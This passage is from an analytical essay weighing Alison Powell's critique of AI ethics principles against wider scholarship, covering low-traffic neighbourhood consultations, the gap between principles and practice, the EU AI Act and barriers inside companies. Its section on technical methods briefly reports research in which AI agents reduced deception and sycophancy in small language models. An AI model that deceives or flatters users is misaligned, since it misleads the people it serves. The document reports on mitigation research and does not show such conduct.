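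By these standards JUST AI did fairly well on payment, but less well on duration and power. The fellowships were supposed to last six months, although the first round ran until the end of 2021. The fellows chose what to work on, but the funders chose the fellows and set the budget. That is normal for a research grant and hardly amounts to participation-washing, but it means the programme was a small test of Powell's ideas about power.

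### Consultation on low-traffic neighbourhoods

Powell's more recent research is about low-traffic neighbourhoods, where the public did have something at stake. In these schemes, a council stops drivers from using residential streets as through routes. Several inner London councils introduced them as experiments during the Covid-19 lockdowns and consulted residents afterwards, relying on data and predictions about traffic and air quality. For *Objectivity vs affect* (2024), Powell spent two years studying a private Facebook group that presented itself as a supportive space for working-class people critical of the schemes.

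Powell argues that the consultations treated numbers as more legitimate than residents' feelings and experiences. Members of the group came to associate data with an elite that was excluding them, and offered their own posts as "vernacular data" instead. Over time, strong feelings in the group began to support conspiratorial content. In a related chapter, *Data-based frictions in civic action* (2024), she describes people who came to see all government-collected data as illegitimate when they had no way to make their opposition heard.

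In Powell's earlier work on the Knowle West damp project, friction had produced solidarity, but in London it turned into animosity. She now argues that disagreement helps only where an official process makes room for strong feelings.

The evidence fits her explanation but doesn't rule out others. Some members of the private opponents' group may have rejected the data because it favoured a scheme they already disliked, or because they distrusted the council for other reasons. Comparing the case with a borough that consulted differently would help to separate these possibilities. The group is useful for studying how distrust develops, but it is a poor guide to what most residents thought.

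Powell's account of the dispute over evidence has some support from Verlinghieri and colleagues (2025), who also describe evidence as a source of conflict, with residents criticising councils and academics for preferring measurements to experience. But they add that research has found the schemes' effects to be generally positive, which makes Powell's advice harder to follow. A council that gives more weight to strong feelings may drop a scheme that improves most people's lives, and the angriest residents are not necessarily those with the least power.

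Deliberation may be a way to hear people's experiences without simply counting complaints. *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods*, by the social research organisation NatCen, describes online workshops in which people who lived or worked in three areas with such schemes made recommendations for future ones, including on consultation. The workshops show that residents can discuss these schemes constructively when somebody organises the discussion well. It is less certain that a workshop would have satisfied the members of Powell's Facebook group, since people who accept an invitation to one may be more willing to compromise.

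Recent work on AI itself has mostly asked the public for their views. A nationally representative survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of the UK public would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation. For its 2025 report *Making good*, the institute asked communities around the country what "public good" meant in relation to AI. In a short summary, it said that people saw good as joyful and not just about technology, had diverse ideas of it, and thought a good society supports everyone. A summary has to simplify, but these statements are about as general as the corporate principles Powell criticises. A council choosing benefits software would still have to decide how many wrongly flagged claimants to tolerate, and claimants would need a say in that decision before the council signed the contract.

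## How well does her case stand up in the wider debate on principles and practice?

Other researchers shared Powell's doubts about lists of principles, and several had written about the gap between principles and practice before JUST AI began in 2020. They disagreed about its cause, and so about what companies and governments should do. Some thought principles were too vague to apply without better tools and institutions, while others called them useless or a cover for business as usual. Powell is among those who blame the gap on a neglect of power and context.

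### Three explanations for the gap

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that principles are a useful start because people from different fields can agree on them and build standards and laws on them. But phrases like "the benefit of humanity" win agreement because they commit nobody to much, and more definite principles conflict in practice. For instance, a House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. That rule could stop a hospital from using software that diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors but cannot explain how, even if every patient wanted the hospital to use it. Whittlestone and her colleagues want researchers and policymakers to study such tensions across many cases, decide how to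 settle them, and write standards based on what they learn.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'* announced a longer report that made a similar argument and called for public engagement and research on disadvantaged groups. Nuffield had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, Powell's partner in JUST AI, so her network had ties to this more moderate criticism from the start.

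Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI with medicine. The principles in AI ethics documents closely resemble those of medical ethics, but doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into daily routines, and licences they can lose. AI developers have much less of all this, and company employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes make a difference only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them. He therefore wants binding accountability, independent audits, and licences for the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial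 recognition.

Better tools are another remedy for vagueness. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found into a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The largest cluster was of mostly statistical methods for explaining a model's decisions during testing. Few of the tools were easy to use, and they tended to protect individuals more than groups. Morley and her colleagues suspect that explanation attracted so much work partly because it looks like a problem mathematics can solve. They want more and better tools, but their finding supports Powell's argument that organisations favour problems they can specify well.

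The media scholar Luke Munn is harsher in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022). He calls the principles meaningless because people can define them as they like, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. He cites interviews at five companies where everyone agreed that ethics mattered but said their AI development did not take it into account. He also cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions.

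This is good evidence that publishing principles does little by itself, but Munn goes further and calls principles dangerous because they take money and expertise away from more effective work. He doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to that work. A company that closed its ethics team might keep the savings. Munn was milder in an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, calling a professional code "good as a starting point".

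Powell's explanation is closest to that of Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues, who argued in 2020 that AI ethics lacks force because people use it in place of regulation. According to the Ethics Blog's summary of their argument, companies can use declarations of values to avoid legal limits. Rességuier and Rodrigues also think that treating ethics as a weak kind of law wastes its real strength, which is helping people notice what is new in a situation. Powell likewise wants people to study particular settings, though she puts more emphasis on who has the power to set the goals.

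Suppose a council that has promised to treat claimants fairly wants to buy software that flags suspicious benefit claims. Whittlestone and her colleagues would have the council decide how many honest claimants it is willing to flag wrongly to catch more fraud. Mittelstadt would look for a licensed developer and an independent auditor. Munn would have the council test the software's accuracy and work with the groups most likely to suffer from its mistakes. Under Powell's approach, the council would start earlier, by asking who decided that fraud was the main problem, when it might have looked for eligible people who never claim. It would also ask what caseworkers and claimants are likely to do once the software arrives.

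A council could follow all this advice. The explanations also overlap. Mittelstadt warns against "technological solutionism" and complains that AI ethics rarely questions business interests. He and Powell agree that better tools alone won't close the gap between principles and practice. But he relies more than she does on professional institutions and law, and he gives governments more definite instructions.

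### Did the principles leave out justice?

In her founding essay, Powell claimed that the focus on high-level principles displaces justice. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) had already reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found that 68 mentioned justice or fairness, more than mentioned any other principle except transparency. If Powell meant that the documents omit the word or the general idea of justice, she was wrong.

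The documents' interpretations of justice are more favourable to her case. They mostly described it as fairness and the prevention of bias and discrimination, though private companies mentioned discrimination much less often than the other two groups. Some documents also asked for a right to appeal, for redress, or for a fair share of AI's benefits. Only six mentioned solidarity, which included measures such as a social safety net for people who lose work. The common good, which Powell also thought was missing, came under the broader heading of doing good. That heading appeared in 41 documents, but few of them defined what doing good meant.

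Jobin and her colleagues did not count references to power. They cite only one document that aims to reduce concentrations of power, in a passage about doing good. Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, offers a clear counterexample to any claim that guidelines ignore power altogether. The Montréal Declaration, which the University of Montréal published in 2018, says that AI development must "help eliminate relationships of domination between groups and people" that rest on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. Powell's claim about justice as a matter of power therefore holds as a generalisation, with exceptions.

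The review also shows that her description applies to only some AI ethics documents. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. The sample includes reports from critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute. Twenty-four documents were for the issuer's own staff or members, which fits her account of self-improvement, but another 27 addressed several groups.

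Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, suggest how justice might get lost, which Powell's essay does not explain. They found that public bodies, experts and companies have different priorities, and that treating the most frequent principles as common ground excludes many contested ones. A committee that adopted the five most common principles from the 84 documents would keep "justice and fairness" but drop solidarity, even if no member opposed it.

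### The case for principles

A published principle gives people something to hold an organisation to. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors treat failure to meet its declared principles as a risk, and check for it before the company releases a system. Munn recommends this framework as one of his alternatives to ethical principles, although the auditors would have nothing to check against without principles. The method's weakness is that a company that promises little will pass easily. Still, an employee who objects to a product is in a stronger position if she can quote her employer's commitments.

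Lundgren, a philosopher, replies to Munn that guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence" and that better ones already exist. Many of his examples come from a set of more than 70 requirements that he helped write. One requires developers to balance how well a system performs against how well they can explain it, with advice to give explanation more weight in policing than in healthcare. In Lundgren's view, a requirement is workable if a non-expert can tell whether someone has met it, even if the guideline doesn't include instructions for building the product.

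Lundgren also argues that some vagueness is useful, because two reasonable measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together. In the benefits example, suppose fraud is more common in one group of claimants than in another and the software makes mistakes. The council might want a given risk score to mean the same probability of fraud in both groups, and also want honest claimants in both groups to face the same chance of being wrongly flagged. It generally can't have both, so a guideline to "be fair" leaves room for a choice that depends on the case. Lundgren would require developers to choose a measure, test the system against it, and publish their choice.

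That would improve on most corporate statements, but it doesn't answer Powell's question about who decides. Lundgren says users can look at the developer's choices and decide whether they want the product, though he admits this is an imperfect fix when the available products are much alike. The benefits claimant, however, isn't choosing a product. Some of his examples are also less definite than he suggests. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company had followed a guideline to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior."

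In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that technology companies use ethics to keep up appearances and resist regulation. But she argues that critics are wrong to conclude that ethics is nothing more than this, a mistake she calls "ethics bashing". In her view, moral philosophy is also a way of examining practices and comparing policies, including the choice between self-regulation and law. Powell mostly avoids the mistake, because she wants people to practise ethics differently rather than abandon it.

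More recently, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt has argued that such accusations have limits. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026), he warns that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. His warning applies less to Powell than to critics who blame companies for everything, since her work on smart cities criticised activists for repeating the patterns of thought they opposed.

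### Principles that became law

Principles can also lead to enforceable rules, and the most important example comes from the European Union. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. But according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry representatives among the group's 52 experts got its unalterable principles deleted. This clearly illustrates Powell's point that powerful people decide what counts as ethical.

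Yet the EU later passed the AI Act, whose preamble refers to those guidelines and which bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

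In their 2022 paper on "technology for good", Powell and her colleagues argued that separating ethics from regulation weakens accountability. The Act fits this claim, because it gives the Commission penalties that the guidelines lacked. It also counts against the stronger suspicion that voluntary ethics prevents legislation, since in Europe the guidelines came first and the law still followed. But this one case can't show that the guidelines helped bring about the Act, or that similar documents haven't delayed laws elsewhere. Binding rules were rare when Powell and her colleagues were writing. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022) reports that only eight of the 173 sets of principles in one inventory were binding agreements.

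Mittelstadt proposed that a principled approach could count as successful if it produced a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to put the interests of users and data subjects first. The Act provides a common framework but doesn't make AI companies owe their users the kind of loyalty that doctors owe patients. The Commission holds the new powers over general-purpose models, so people harmed by a model can't use them. And if Powell is right about compliance, some companies will treat their new duties as boxes to tick, although the risk of a large fine gives them more reason to do so honestly.

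### Critics write principles too

Powell intends her own sociotechnical principles to respond to inequalities, including injustice in whose knowledge counts. Her LSE profile lists reciprocity, repairability and temporality but doesn't define them. Reciprocity might mean that a hospital gives patients something in return for using their data, and repairability might mean that a council can fix a system without going back to its supplier. Temporality could require a health service to judge a product over years instead of during a short trial.

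These words are no more specific than "fairness", and they could conflict in the same way. For example, a council might have to keep more records about its residents to make a system easy to repair, when the residents want those records deleted. Powell's main defence is that she plans to test her principles with the communities that would live with them. If that testing is what would make her principles better, she objects less to short statements of value than to who writes them and what happens afterwards. She has not yet shown that principles written this way work better.

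Data justice scholars have taken a similar step. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* proposes four benchmarks for arrangements such as data trusts and data cooperatives: protecting public infrastructure and public goods, inclusiveness, contestability and accountability, and global responsibility. Any company could list inclusiveness among its principles, but these benchmarks are used to test whether an arrangement would redistribute power, which few company principles attempt.

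### What technical methods can do

Powell's criticism of technical fixes needs the same care, because some harms can be specified, measured and reduced. Munn's own example is facial analysis software that misclassified people because light-skinned faces dominated the data. Researchers showed the problem by testing the software on a new dataset balanced by gender and skin type. Their measurements helped people whom the industry had neglected, and identified the software's failures more precisely than a general discussion of justice could have.

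*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes a more recent case, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked as researchers and reduced ten measurable failures in small open language models. The failures included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

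This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technical work on ethical problems is only a distraction. Making a deceptive model more honest benefits the people it would deceive, whoever owns it. The result is a weaker answer to Powell, who accepts that technology can help. The agents worked on failures that people had already described well enough to measure, which is rarely true of the problems of justice that concern her. Somebody also had to choose the ten failures. A perfectly honest model could still help a council pursue claimants it should have left alone.

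Powell has not addressed this research, or alignment research in general, so it is unclear how far she would extend her criticism to it. Her writing on optimisation is about cities and public services, where people disagree about the goal. Few users want a chatbot to deceive them, so with deception it matters less whose goal the chatbot serves. It matters more with sycophancy, because a company may profit from a model that flatters people and some users may enjoy the flattery.

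### Ethics work inside companies

Good methods also need someone with the authority to use them. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed research on what stops organisations from acting on their commitments and identified four common barriers. People may see technology as neutral, lack the power to act, or treat their component as separate from the finished system and its effects as somebody else's job. The fourth barrier is the organisation's culture.

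Ruster then compared these barriers with the available remedies, using a framework of four places to intervene in a system: its purpose, its rules and incentives, its processes, and its technical parameters. The barriers occurred in all four places, but technical approaches did not address all four. For example, a toolkit that finds bias in a dataset does not give an engineer the authority to delay a launch.

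The problem is also older than AI. Ruster cites a study of America's thousand largest companies in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted cheap measures such as ethics policies and codes but varied widely in whether they followed them. A 2024 study of large global firms similarly found that extensive implementation of responsible AI was still rare.

Ruster's review is the best recent support for the explanation that Powell and Rességuier favour, and it covers a wider range of organisations than Powell's fieldwork with start-ups. But it is not a neutral test, because Ruster starts from the view that technology and social arrangements belong together and has to judge where each barrier fits in the framework. The review also shows what tools fail to address, but not that changes in power would do better. A study could test this by comparing whether companies whose ethics staff can block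 a release put out fewer harmful products than companies whose ethics staff can only give advice.
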